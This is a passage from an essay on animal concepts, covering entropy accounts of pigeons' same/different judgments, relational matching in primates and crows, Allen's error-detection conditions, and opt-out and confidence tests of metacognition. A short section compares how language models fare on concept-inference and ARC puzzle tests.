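The explanation uses entropy, a measure of variety from information theory. A display's entropy, in bits, is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the kinds of icon present, where *p* is each kind's proportion of the icons.

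- Sixteen identical icons: there is one kind, with *p* = 1. Since log₂ 1 = 0, the entropy is 0.
- Sixteen different icons: there are 16 kinds, each with *p* = 1/16. Since log₂ (1/16) = −4, each contributes 4/16, and the total is 4 bits.
- Two identical icons: again one kind with *p* = 1, so 0.
- Two different icons: there are two kinds, each with *p* = 1/2. Since log₂ (1/2) = −1, each contributes 1/2, and the total is 1 bit.

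A pigeon that learned to respond to variety would have learned one answer for 0 bits of entropy and another for 4. Two different icons have 1 bit, which is closer to 0 than to 4, so this pigeon should call them "same". Its answers to identical icons should not change with the number of icons, because their entropy is always 0. *An Information-Theoretic Account of Same-Different Discrimination* points out that the first prediction is odd for an animal that understands "different", since two different things are as different as sixteen.

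In *Effects of Number of Items on the Pigeon's Discrimination*, Young, Wasserman and Garner trained pigeons on displays of 16 icons and then tested them on smaller displays. They rewarded every answer on the smaller displays so that the birds would keep responding. Zentall and colleagues report the accuracy figures below.

| Icons in the display | Entropy if all are the same | Entropy if all are different | Correct answers |
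|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 49% |
| 4 | 0 | 2.00 | 54% |
| 8 | 0 | 3.00 | 73% |
| 12 | 0 | 3.58 | 79% |
| 14 | 0 | 3.81 | 83% |
| 16 | 0 | 4.00 | 89% |

The birds scored 49 per cent with two icons because they called nearly every display "same", not because they were guessing. They were as accurate as ever with identical icons, so all of the decline came from displays of different icons, as the entropy account predicts.

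Mixed displays give further support. A display with two kinds of icon and eight copies of each has an entropy of 1 bit, one with four kinds and four copies of each has 2 bits, and one with eight kinds and two copies of each has 3 bits. The pigeons' tendency to answer "different" rose smoothly with entropy. They might have been counting kinds of icon, so Young and Wasserman made displays that always had four kinds and varied only the number of copies of each. Thirteen copies of one icon and one each of three others give about 1 bit, while four copies of each give 2. The birds still answered "different" more often when entropy was higher. Across three experiments, entropy accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in their answers between types of display, against 70 per cent for the number of kinds.

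Baboons behaved in much the same way. They scored 91 per cent on the training icons and 81 per cent on new ones, gave graded answers to displays that mixed identical and different icons, and did worse when displays had fewer icons. In *Same-Different Conceptualization by Baboons (Papio papio)*, Wasserman and Fagot also report tests with blurred and misaligned icons, which suggested that the baboons were not simply responding to how orderly the display looked.

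Most college students who learned the task from feedback alone, without being given the words "same" or "different", responded differently from the pigeons. About 80 per cent of them treated any display with an odd icon in it as different and were hardly affected by the number of icons. The other 20 per cent answered like the pigeons. Zentall and colleagues suggest that having the words may turn a judgment of degree into a judgment of kind. They also offer the more deflationary possibility that everyone perceives variety on a scale, and most people draw the line between same and different very near zero, while pigeons draw it further up.

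Entropy does not fully explain same/different judgments. According to *Avian Visual Cognition*, an online book on birds' vision, pigeons that see the icons one after another answer "different" more often when the different kinds are spread through the sequence, even though this doesn't change the entropy. Pigeons that train on pairs from the start can also learn to tell two identical pictures from two different ones.

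This last result does not rule out the possibility that pigeons respond to variety. A pair has an entropy of 0 or 1 bit, so a pigeon trained on pairs could classify every pair correctly by calling anything below half a bit "same". A more informative test would train birds on pairs and then show them fifteen copies of one icon with a single odd one. That display has an entropy of about 0.34 bits, so a bird responding to variety should call it "same", while a bird that takes "same" to mean that everything matches should call it "different".

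### Matching one pair to another

Relational matching-to-sample extends the test to relations between objects. The animal sees a pair, such as two padlocks, and must choose between two other pairs, such as two cups or a shoe and a ball. Since no object in the sample appears in either choice, the animal must match the relation in one pair to the relation in another. If the sample is instead a pencil and an eraser, the shoe and ball are the correct choice. Psychologists often treat this as a simple form of analogy.

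For many years, the only animals that had passed the test with pairs were some chimpanzees. The first was Sarah, whom David Premack had trained to use plastic symbols as a kind of language. Thompson, Oden and Boysen later tested three others that had no language training but had learned to choose a heart shape after seeing two identical objects and a diagonal shape after seeing two different ones. They matched pairs correctly on 80 to 88 per cent of trials, with these symbols out of sight and every choice rewarded so that they could not learn the answer from the test. The infant chimpanzees that had readily matched single objects failed to match pairs, whatever training they received.

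Thompson and colleagues proposed that the symbols explained the chimpanzees' success. A chimpanzee that sees two padlocks may recall the heart symbol, recall it again on seeing two cups, and then only need to match heart to heart. Young children also benefit from labels. In an experiment by Rattermann and Gentner, each child watched an adult hide a sticker under one of three objects that ran from large to small, and had to look under the corresponding object in a second set. The two sets overlapped in size, so the object that looked the same as the adult's was in the wrong position. Three-year-olds found the right object only 32 per cent of the time when the objects were richly detailed, and 54 per cent when they were plain. When they learned to call the objects "Daddy", "Mommy" and "Baby", they found it 84 per cent of the time.

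Learning symbols for "same" and "different" doesn't enable every species to match pairs by those relations. Macaques learned to choose a circle after identical pairs and a triangle after different ones, and they did this with new pairs too, but they performed at chance when they had to match one pair to another. So an animal can respond reliably to sameness in one task but be unable to use that ability in another, which matters if a concept is supposed to be usable in more than one task.

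In *Discriminating the relation between relations* (Fagot, Wasserman and Young, 2001), two baboons learned to match one display of 16 icons to another. Their performance fell when the samples had fewer icons, and with samples of two or four different icons they strongly tended to choose "same". People also did somewhat worse with fewer icons, but without that bias. *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* (Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues, 2011) tested five capuchins with various numbers of items and with small and large training sets, and found the first evidence of relational matching in a New World monkey.

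Two hooded crows in Moscow later passed the version with pairs, apparently without being taught it. In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015) had trained the birds only to match a card to an identical card, by colour, shape or number of items. In the test, the sample card lay between two cups, each covered by another card, and the crow uncovered one to look for mealworms. Each session had 36 trials in which one choice was identical to the sample, and 12 in which the correct choice matched it only in the relation between the paired items. Both cups held food on those 12 trials. The pairs were the same or different in size for eight sessions, then in shape for eight and in colour for eight.

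In the first session of each kind, the crows chose the relational match on 56 of 72 trials, or 78 per cent. They did no worse on these trials than on those with an identical card available, where they scored 73 per cent. Over all eight sessions the results were a little lower. One bird averaged about 69 per cent on relational trials and the other about 75. The first bird was weakest on colour, at 61 per cent. Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues (2015), in *Analogical reasoning in amazons*, repeated the approach with two young orange-winged amazon parrots, which also matched pairs without training on relations.

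Four birds is a small sample, and Dymond and Stewart (2016), in *Relational and Analogical Reasoning in Comparative Cognition*, found several faults in the crow experiment. The experimenter judged by ear, from behind a screen, whether the bird had chosen correctly, and no second observer checked these judgments. The crows did not have to touch the sample before choosing, so they may not always have attended to it. They might also have heard or smelled the mealworms. This could have helped them in training, but it can't explain their performance in the relational trials, where there were worms under both cards.

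A more serious worry is that the crows may have seen each card as a single pattern. Dymond and Stewart take this worry from the psychologist Jennifer Vonk. On colour trials, the crows could have matched cards by whether they had one colour or two. On size trials, the larger shape was always on the left, which gave every "different" card a similar outline. Smirnova and colleagues point out that they arranged the shapes diagonally in the later phases and the crows did no worse. This answers the objection about outlines, but not the one about the number of colours.

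### Variety or relation

In 2008 Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that, in general, such results should not be read as evidence of relational thought. On their account, an animal can pass by estimating how varied each display is and choosing the one closest to the sample in variety. It doesn't have to represent a relation between the items or compare one relation with another. The objection applies to the crows as well as the baboons. Measured as entropy, the variety of two identical shapes is 0 and that of two different shapes is 1, so matching by relation and matching by variety give the same answer on every trial. In Allen and Hauser's terms, the two properties are accidentally coextensive.

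Povinelli has since extended the argument. He argues that an animal must perceive particular things as alike or unlike before it can think about sameness itself. If that perception is enough to produce the right choice, thinking about sameness is not needed to explain the choice. He thinks new stimuli cannot help settle the question, because an animal has to recognise something in them to respond at all, so they are never novel "in ways that matter to the debate".

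One reply is that variety is itself a relation. No single icon has an entropy above 0, and a pigeon that has learned to respond to variety can do so with icons it has never seen. Zentall and colleagues therefore accept the entropy account and still conclude that baboons and pigeons match displays by abstract relations. This seems right but incomplete. What these animals have learned does not depend on how any item looks, but a pigeon that responds "same" to two different icons has not learned what people mean by the word. It may have a similar concept, such as uniformity, that differs from ours in displays with few icons.

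Other philosophers and psychologists draw stronger conclusions from the birds that matched pairs. The thesis *The Nonlinguistic Mind* argues that crows and amazons have concepts, because success at relational matching requires awareness of the relations of same and different, and such awareness requires concepts. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli deny that success requires this awareness, and the crow experiment does not settle the question.

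Kroupin and Carey (2022), in *The Importance of Inference in Relational Reasoning*, address the animals that fail. They ran five experiments with human adults, and argue that some differences between populations may come from inductive biases, meaning which kind of pattern a learner tries first, rather than from what the learner can represent. A monkey that looks for matching colours will do badly on a test of matching relations even if it could represent the relation. The crows and parrots fit this suggestion, since matching single items by colour, shape and number may have taught them what kind of pattern to look for.

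If Povinelli is right that no behaviour of this kind could reveal thoughts about relations, then the animals' behaviour cannot count against their having such thoughts either, and he grants that the data are consistent with their having them or lacking them. I put more weight on the narrower objection about variety, because it leads to predictions and experimenters can design tests that avoid the problem. *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* recommends spatial mapping tasks for this reason. In Rattermann and Gentner's version with the stickers, both sets contain three objects of different sizes, so their variety is equal and gives no clue to the answer.

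Dymond and Stewart look instead for relations that don't depend on what the subject can see. For example, a child who hears that Mr X is taller than Mr Y will say that Mr Y is smaller, based only on what was said. In 1982 Sidman and colleagues taught children, rhesus monkeys and baboons to choose certain colours when they saw certain lines, and then tested whether they would choose the lines when they saw the colours. Only the children did, though other researchers have reported success with a sea lion. *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans* reviews the evidence on two of the most famous individual animals, Sarah, who was tested on analogies, and Alex, a grey parrot who named how two objects were alike, and concludes that both cases need further research.

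### How language models infer a concept

Testing a language model with the words "same" and "different" would be a poor equivalent of the pigeons' test, because both words appear an enormous number of times in the model's training data. The chimpanzees had an advantage because they had learned a heart and a diagonal as labels, and a language model starts with a label for nearly every relation people talk about. Models' ability to handle analogies is still interesting because, as Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) point out, they have no built-in machinery for analogy, unlike earlier computer models of it, and their developers do not explicitly train them on it.

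Researchers can get closer to the animal tests by giving a model a description or a few examples and asking it to work out the rest. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a dictionary in reverse. Models saw one or more descriptions paired with words, then had to supply the word for a new description, such as "moon" for "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky". Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, gave exactly the intended word for 80 per cent of descriptions after one example and 89 per cent after 24. Another 66 open models showed similar trends, with larger models generally doing better.

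They then tested whether the model was just looking up descriptions in its examples. They gave it an example that paired the description it was about to be asked about with a wrong label, such as a capital letter or a random string. With only that example, the model repeated the wrong label. As the researchers added correct examples about other things, the model increasingly ignored the wrong label and gave the right word. So it could use the examples to work out what kind of answer to give, even when copying would have been easier. Scrambling the order of words in a description made the model's answers worse, which suggests that it wasn't relying only on the presence of words like "night" and "sky".

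However, the concepts in this experiment were already familiar to the model. Its training data had certainly included text about the moon, probably from many dictionaries. At most, the particular wording and the text presented with it were new, so the test is more like showing a pigeon a new photograph of a tree than asking it to match a pair of shapes.

### Puzzles with coloured grids

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is meant to test concepts that the solver has to form on the spot. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in 2019, based on the view that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns a new skill from little experience. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver is then given another first grid and must produce the second. In one puzzle, each row of a three-by-three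 grid has a single grey cell, and the rule colours the whole row according to whether that cell is on the left, in the middle or on the right.

AI systems did poorly on ARC for several years, but the original version is now nearly solved. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), which is mainly about whether models can put a rule they have inferred to other uses, also tested five models on the 400 puzzles in ARC's public training set. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid for 84 to 89 per cent of the puzzles, MiniMax M2.5 for 73 per cent and Kimi K2.5 for 63 per cent. The models had one attempt at each puzzle, whereas the usual ARC rules allow two, and most of the scores come from settings that limited how long the models could reason. The three leading models now have successors. Chollet and his colleagues have also released two harder sets, ARC-AGI-2 and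 the interactive ARC-AGI-3.

A model that produces a correct grid may be using a rule that matches the intended one on that grid but not on others. With this in mind, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell built ConceptARC in 2023, grouping ARC-like puzzles around simple concepts, such as inside and outside, so that a solver has to apply each concept in several ways. Beger and colleagues report that in later work with ConceptARC, models sometimes reached right answers through unintended shortcuts, and sometimes found a plausible rule but failed to carry it out. Counting correct grids can therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's grasp of a concept.

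The puzzles leave some of this open. In the puzzle with the grey cells, the examples don't determine what to do with a row nine cells wide. One program that generates extra examples divides the row into three regions and colours it by the region that contains the grey cell. That is consistent with the examples, but a person would have no particular reason to expect it, and a solver who stuck to grids of width three would not have misunderstood anything. This is again the problem of extension and intension, since a handful of examples fits many rules.

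### What a model has already read

Experimenters can usually be confident that an animal has not met the test before. The crows in Moscow were new to experiments. Giurfa concedes that nobody could control what the honeybees had learned while foraging, but they are very unlikely to have come across a maze with striped cards. Experimenters usually can't be as confident about a language model, because its training text includes a large share of what people have published online, including tests, their answers and discussions of both, and outsiders seldom have a full list of what went in.

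Beger and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI's earlier model o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 were trained on ARC's public training puzzles, and think other leading models probably were too. This is legitimate, since the set is meant for training. Other researchers have also published programs that generate endless further examples of each puzzle, and a public programming competition collected short programs that solve the puzzles. A model trained on one of these solutions may have had the puzzle's full rule in its training data.

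Removing exact copies of the test from the training data does not guarantee that its items are new to the model, because a puzzle with its colours exchanged or its grid turned on its side is different text with the same rule. Under the exemplar model, a pigeon with more slides in memory sorts new ones better, and a language model trained on trillions of words has a very large number of examples to draw on. The language model may not store examples this way, but the experimenter cannot assume that an item that looks unfamiliar is unlike everything in the training data.

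The obvious remedy is to write new tests. Beger and colleagues made 50 new puzzles by hand, each of which at least one colleague who had not written it could solve. All five models produced fewer correct grids than on the public set, and the gaps between the models widened. These results would be expected if familiarity had raised the earlier scores, but the new puzzles are probably also harder. Beger and colleagues estimate that their difficulty falls between that of the original ARC and ARC-AGI-2, so the drop does not measure the effect of familiarity alone. The researchers have also put the puzzles online, so later models may train on them.

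Testing relations partly solves this problem, for the same reason that it was the better test for animals. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of twenty letters, far more than all the text anyone has written, so an experimenter can generate two strings at random and be practically certain that no model has seen either. If the model can tell whether they are the same, it has not remembered the answer. The doubt that Cope and colleagues raised about bees still applies. Names and phrases recur constantly in ordinary text, and detecting repetition helps a network predict that text, so a model could pass this test with a repetition detector and still have no representation of sameness that it could use for anything else.

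## Detecting one's own misclassifications

In the tests so far, the experimenters decided what counted as a mistake. When a pigeon in Herrnstein's laboratory pecked at the slide of celery, it was wrong because the experimenters had put celery among the non-trees. The bird may have had no standard of its own. But classification, unlike discrimination, has to leave room for mistakes and corrections. An animal that noticed its own mistakes would therefore give better evidence of classifying than one that merely made few.

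### Allen's three conditions

In *Animal Concepts Revisited*, Colin Allen proposed that we may reasonably credit an animal with a concept of X, such as the concept of a tree, if it meets three conditions:

1. It systematically discriminates some Xs from some non-Xs.
2. It can detect some of its own errors in discriminating Xs from non-Xs.
3. It can learn to discriminate them better as a consequence of detecting those errors.

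Pigeons and ants easily meet the first condition, but Allen's argument depends on the second. To detect an error, an animal must compare two things. If a pigeon's only representation of trees is how the slide in front of it looks, then when the celery looks like a tree, the bird has nothing to compare with that appearance and cannot find out that it is wrong. In the passage that Parellada quotes, Allen concludes that an animal that can detect its errors must have "an internal standard of comparison", which represents the world independently of what the animal is perceiving. Allen and Hauser had earlier asked for something similar, a representation of Xs that is separate from the features used to recognize them.

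Allen is right that detecting an error takes a comparison, but the standard of comparison need not be a representation of the category. A dog that barks up an oak and then sees the cat in the maple can correct itself by comparing what it now sees with what it was doing a moment ago. A pigeon that pecks, expects food and gets none has compared an expectation from earlier trials with what happened. That expectation is internal and doesn't come from the present slide alone, but it is about food, not trees. So Allen's argument works only if the animal detects that it was wrong about whether the thing is an X.

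Davidson set a stricter requirement. He held that a creature cannot think it is mistaken about a cat unless it also has the concept of belief.

Allen acknowledged that researchers had not thoroughly investigated the second and third conditions. Parellada thinks the conditions amount to a view about what concepts are, and argues that vervet monkeys meet them. Vervets have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear the leopard call, they climb trees. When they hear the eagle call, they look up and hide in bushes, and when they hear the snake call, they stand on their hind legs and search the grass. Young vervets sometimes give the wrong call but improve with age. Vervets also gradually stop paying attention to an individual that keeps giving false alarms.

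Parellada says that young vervet monkeys correct their calls in light of earlier errors, without any new perceptual information. This is doubtful, because a young vervet that gives the eagle call for a harmless bird can see that no eagle attacks, and may also see the adults look up and go back to feeding. The improvement in its calls does not by itself show that it detected a mistake.

### Two proposed experiments on death

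In 1991 Allen and Hauser described two experiments that would give an animal evidence against a classification it had already made. They chose death as the category because many animals would benefit from recognising it. A mother that goes on caring for a dead infant wastes her effort, and a corpse in the nest is a hazard. Observation alone had not settled whether animals recognise death. Yellow baboon mothers in Kenya, for instance, carry a dead infant for days, walking on three legs, and then leave it on the ground for longer and longer periods while they forage.

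The first is the playback experiment, in which a vervet mother hears a recording of her dead infant's distress call. Vervets respond to such recordings just as they do to real calls. Allen and Hauser considered three ways the mother might respond.

She might look towards the loudspeaker, as she would have when the infant was alive. This would not be evidence for or against her having a concept of death.

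The mother might become agitated and start searching when she hears the call. She may take it to mean that the infant is nearby, or it may startle her because she had registered the infant as dead. To separate these explanations, Allen and Hauser suggested comparing a mother who saw a leopard carry off her infant with another female who knows only that the infant is no longer around. If the call startled only the mother, that would favour the second explanation, but it would not show whether she had thought of the infant as dead or as missing.

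Finally, the mother might hear the call but ignore it, which Allen and Hauser thought the most telling outcome. Young vervets are rarely away from the group for more than an hour or two, and a mother who believed her infant was missing would do best to search. If she doesn't respond several days after the death, this suggests that she does not take the infant to be merely missing. But Allen and Hauser also objected that any mechanism that switched off her response would spare her a useless search. For example, her interest in infants' calls might fade once she has no infant to suckle.

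The mother's silence would at least be hard to explain as ordinary unlearning. To unlearn her response to the call, she would have to hear it repeatedly and find no infant, but a dead infant does not call. Allen and Hauser assumed that her response would change too quickly for unlearning to explain, and Hauser had unpublished data suggesting that vervets do change this quickly. An obvious control would be to remove living infants and play their calls, but Allen and Hauser thought this would usually be unacceptable in wild monkeys. Captive monkeys are a poor substitute because they are used to seeing members of their group taken away and brought back.

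The second experiment tests whether animals revise what they treat as evidence of death. Researchers give one animal a drug that makes it unconscious and weakens its vital signs, so that its companions react as if it were dead. Later, after the drug has worn off and the animal has revived, the researchers drug it again, and then drug a different animal. A person fooled once would be more careful the next time.

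If the companions react the same way each time, they probably do not distinguish death from its signs, and Allen and Hauser would not credit them with a concept. If they change their reaction to both the first animal and the new one, Allen and Hauser would count this as the strongest evidence for a concept. A control would test whether the companions still react normally when they have further evidence of death, such as having seen the animal killed. If the companions change their reaction only to the first animal, they might have a concept of death and think that animal is faking, or they might lack the concept, since they have not applied the lesson to any other animal.

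Allen and Hauser also considered a monkey that recognises death in monkeys and apes but not in birds or trees. The monkey might not know what death is, or it might not care whether a tree is dead. Monsó later proposed a minimal concept of death, which requires less of an animal than the full human concept does. The drug experiment would work with many species, but it has its own ethical problems, which Allen and Hauser illustrated by imagining it done with young children.

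### Being unsure, detecting an error and learning from it

A birdwatcher hesitates between two similar species and writes down "willow warbler". On the way home she remembers that the bird had dark legs, which points to a chiffchaff. The next time she sees a similar bird, she checks its legs first. She was unsure before she answered, detected an error afterwards, and learned from it. Each of these can happen without the others. People are often unsure about answers that are right, and they discover mistakes in answers they were sure of. They can also improve because a teacher corrects them, without detecting the error themselves.

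Allen's second condition is about detecting errors, and the third is about learning from the errors detected. Most experiments on animals instead test whether an animal can tell that it is unsure. They belong to the study of metacognition, the monitoring or control of one's own mental states. The usual method is the opt-out test, in which the subject can decline a trial. If it declines mainly the trials it would have got wrong, it may be monitoring its uncertainty.

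### Declining difficult trials

J. David Smith and colleagues reported the first of these experiments in 1995, and Hampton describes it in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*. Smith's team trained a bottlenose dolphin to press a left paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and a right paddle for any lower tone, from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. The dolphin made more mistakes as the tones approached 2,100 Hz. The team then added a third paddle, which replaced the trial with an easy one, a tone of 1,200 Hz. The dolphin rarely pressed this paddle after low tones but pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz.

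Hampton asks whether the dolphin was using information that only it had. A person who wants to know whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book has to search her memory, and nobody else can do it for her. But she can use her training and what six-year-olds usually ask to judge whether she could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, and a friend could judge about as well. Hampton calls the first kind of mechanism private and the second public, and gives three public explanations for results like the dolphin's.

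The dolphin may have learned that tones just below 2,100 Hz seldom brought a reward, and pressed the third paddle whenever it heard one. Hampton suggests checking this by moving the task to a new range, with 3,100 Hz against tones from 2,200 to 3,099 Hz. A dolphin monitoring its uncertainty should decline the difficult trials immediately, while one that had learned about particular tones would have to learn again. The dolphin also wavered when the tones were close to 2,100 Hz, so it may have learned to press the third paddle whenever it noticed itself wavering. Finally, the three paddles were available together and may have competed for its response. On a hard trial the dolphin would have had no strong tendency to press left or right, which would have made it more likely to press the third paddle.

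Later experiments ruled out some of these explanations. In 1998 Smith's group showed two monkeys lists of four random polygons and then asked whether a single polygon had been on the list. Like people, the monkeys remembered the first and last items best, and they declined trials more often when the polygon came from the middle. The experimenters had assigned 101 polygons to positions at random, so a polygon's appearance gave no clue to how well the monkey would remember it. One monkey, Baker, also declined many trials with polygons that had not been on the list, even though he did well on those. Hampton suspects that Baker may have been slow on these trials and used that slowness as his cue.

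Hampton's 2001 experiment is the strongest of the early ones. Macaques saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from others. After the delay, but before the test pictures appeared, they could take the test for a favoured food or decline it for a less desirable one. On some trials they had to take the test. They were more accurate when they chose to take it than when they had to, so they were declining tests they would have tended to fail. They also declined more often after longer delays. When the experimenter showed no picture at the start, leaving them nothing to remember, they overwhelmingly declined.

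Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted this design for rats in 2007, as Crystal describes in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (2019). Each rat heard a noise and had to press one lever if it was short, from 2 to 3.62 seconds, or another if it was long, from 4.42 to 8 seconds. The rat received six food pellets for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. On some trials, it could decline the test before the levers appeared and receive three pellets. The rats declined more often when the noise was near the middle of the range. Their accuracy fell on these harder noises, but it fell less when they had chosen to take the test than when they had no choice.

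These results are less impressive than they seem. A rat that guesses gets six pellets half the time, for an average of three, which is also what it gets for declining. So declining earned a rat no extra food unless it would have done worse than chance, though a rat may still prefer a certain reward to a gamble. The results Crystal shows also come from only three rats.

Another test for uncertainty lets the animal find out more before it chooses. Experimenters hid food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in view of the animal and sometimes not. The animal could choose a tube at once or first bend down and look inside. Children, chimpanzees, orangutans and rhesus macaques looked mainly when they had not seen where the food went. The results for capuchins were less clear. In *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, a pilot study, none of four rats sought information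 in this way, though the researchers warn that a larger group might have included some that did. They add that early studies with three pigeons also failed to find this, while later studies with different tasks succeeded.

In a review, Hampton judges whether each of the three public explanations could account for these results. The table also includes a 2007 experiment in which monkeys placed bets after answering.

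| Experiment | Cue in the test itself | Animal's own hesitation | Competing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, tones | possible | possible | possible |
| Monkeys, lists of polygons | excluded | possible | possible |
| Macaques, food in tubes | unlikely | unlikely | possible |
| Rats, short and long noises | possible | unlikely | excluded |
| Macaques, declining before the test | excluded | unlikely | excluded |
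| Monkeys, betting after the answer | excluded | possible | excluded |

### Opting out without monitoring uncertainty

Hampton did not intend the list of explanations to be complete. Smith and three colleagues had published another in 2008, and it changed Crystal's mind about the rats. It assumes that each possible response has a strength, and that the animal makes the strongest one. Because declining has always brought some reward, it has a small strength that is the same for every stimulus.

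In a version for the rats, with invented numbers, the noises lie on a scale from 0 (shortest) to 4 (longest). The strength of the "short" response is exp(−*d*), where *d* is a noise's distance from 0, and the strength of the "long" response falls off in the same way from 4. The strength of declining is always 0.20.

- A noise that sounds like 1 on this scale gives "short" a strength of exp(−1) = 0.37 and "long" a strength of exp(−3) = 0.05. The rat answers "short".
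- A noise that sounds like 2.1 gives "short" a strength of exp(−2.1) = 0.12 and "long" a strength of exp(−1.9) = 0.15. Both are below 0.20, so the rat declines.

This rat declines whenever a noise sounds like it is between about 1.6 and 2.4, where mistakes are most likely. It is also more accurate when it can decline. Suppose a noise at 1.8, which is short, sounds like 2.1. If the rat has to take the test, it wrongly answers "long", but if it can decline, it does, and the trial doesn't count toward its accuracy. The model therefore reproduces both main results without anything that monitors uncertainty.

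Crystal applies the same model to Hampton's macaques, replacing the two response strengths with a memory that fades over time. The monkey declines the test when its memory is weaker than its constant tendency to decline. The model also accounts for the trials with longer delays and those with no picture to remember. Le Pelley's separate model, based on ordinary associative learning, reproduces many of the same results.

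The two sides may disagree more about vocabulary than about what happens in the monkey. In Crystal's version, whether the monkey declines depends on the strength of its memory, which no onlooker could see, and this is much like what Hampton means by a private mechanism. But the monkey does not have to represent its memory as weak, any more than a person has to think about hunger to eat. The results show that macaques' choices depend on how well they remember, but not that macaques think about their own memories.

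### Betting on an answer already given

An animal that declines a trial has not made an error, so researchers studying error detection need a measure taken after the animal chooses but before it gets any feedback.

*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes a test that Kornell, Son and Terrace devised for rhesus monkeys. The monkeys saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine, so guessing would be right one time in nine. After answering, each monkey touched one of two icons. The high-confidence icon brought a large reward if the answer was correct and nothing if it was wrong. The low-confidence icon brought a small reward either way. The monkeys chose high confidence more often after correct answers than after errors.

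This result comes closer to meeting Allen's second condition. The monkey bets after it has answered, so the bet cannot compete with the answer, and the betting carried over from perceptual tasks to a memory task. But the monkeys tended to answer more slowly when they were wrong, and Hampton points out that they could have learned to bet low after a slow answer.

Experiments with rats give some reason to doubt that slowness is the whole explanation. They measure how long a rat will wait for a reward after choosing, on the assumption that it will wait longer if it is more confident. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* found that waiting time reflected confidence in a perceptual choice much more faithfully than reaction time did. If the rats had based their waiting only on how quickly they had answered, waiting time should not have been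 the better guide. *Rats use memory confidence to guide decisions* (Joo et al., 2021) also measured waiting time, but after choices that depended on spatial memory. This gave a graded measure on every trial, over thousands of trials per rat, whereas an opt-out test shows only whether the animal accepted or declined.

There is also evidence that macaques' confidence depends partly on different processes from their choices. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* describes an experiment that measured macaques' confidence by how much time they wagered after a choice. Disturbing a small area of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, with a magnetic pulse affected how well the monkeys' confidence matched their accuracy, independently of how well they did the task. The researchers also found that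 the monkeys' metacognition about memory was largely separate from their metacognition about perception.

That separation matters for Allen's proposal because these experiments tested memory for pictures and places, or simple perceptual judgments such as pitch and duration. None tested judgments about whether something was a tree or was dead. If monitoring in one domain is weak evidence of monitoring in another, we cannot assume that a monkey that bets sensibly on its memory would also notice that it had mistaken celery for a tree.

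A low bet also does not necessarily mean that the animal has detected an error. It may bet low because its memory was already weak before it answered. The birdwatcher who remembers the dark legs, by contrast, changes her mind about an answer she has already given. To test for something similar in an animal, experimenters could let it take back its answer before the reward and see whether it withdraws wrong answers that it gave without hesitation.

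### How an animal can learn from mistakes it does not detect

Allen's third condition needs the most care, because almost any animal that learns seems to meet it. Animals make mistakes, the mistakes cost them food, and they make fewer of them later. A standard rule of learning produces this improvement without any detection of misclassifications:

change in expectation = learning rate × (outcome − expectation)

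Suppose celery looks enough like a tree that a pigeon's expectation of food is 0.6, where 1 means food is certain. The bird pecks and gets nothing, so the outcome is 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, the change is 0.2 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.12, and the expectation falls to 0.48. After two more unrewarded trials it is about 0.31. If a real tree also starts at 0.6 but brings food each time, its expectation rises to 0.68, then 0.74, then 0.80. The pigeon treated the two alike at first, but after three trials with each it expects food from the tree more than twice as strongly as from the celery.

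The pigeon now discriminates better because of its mistakes, but nothing in the calculation represents the celery as a non-tree, or the earlier peck as a misclassification. The rule also has a counterpart in the brain. Bayer and Glimcher (2005) found that single dopamine neurons encoded the difference between the reward received and the reward expected as subjects learned by trial and error when to move their eyes for juice. Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz (2003) found a second response in dopamine neurons, which built up until the time of the possible reward and varied with the reward's uncertainty, which is greatest when the chance of a reward is one half. So a brain can carry signals of both error and uncertainty that concern rewards rather than its own classifications.

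The difference in the brackets is the same whether the pigeon misclassified the slide or the feeder failed. Suppose the bird pecks at a slide that does show a tree, and the feeder jams. The outcome is again 0, and the expectation again falls from 0.6 to 0.48, although the bird classified the slide correctly. Someone defending Allen could call this difference an error signal and conclude that the pigeon detects an error, but an animal that detected its misclassifications would have to treat these two cases differently at least some of the time.

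The learning rule also weakens the evidence from what Allen and Hauser took to be the best outcome of their drug experiment. If a motionless companion revives, the link between stillness and the animals' usual reaction to a corpse becomes weaker. A second drugged companion looks much like the first, so the change would carry over to it through stimulus generalisation. An animal they had seen killed would have other cues, such as wounds, whose links had not weakened, so they would react to it normally. Allen and Hauser hoped for exactly these results, including the control. A large change after a single revival would be harder to explain with a low learning rate, but the rule does not specify the rate. The playback experiment does not have this weakness, because the mother has had no chance to learn that nothing follows the call.

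### Removing the correction from outside

One objection to the pigeon example is that the bird learned of its error from the missing food, whereas Allen's second condition seems to require the animal to detect the error for itself. On this reading, the informative experiments withhold the outcome, or at least separate it from the choice.

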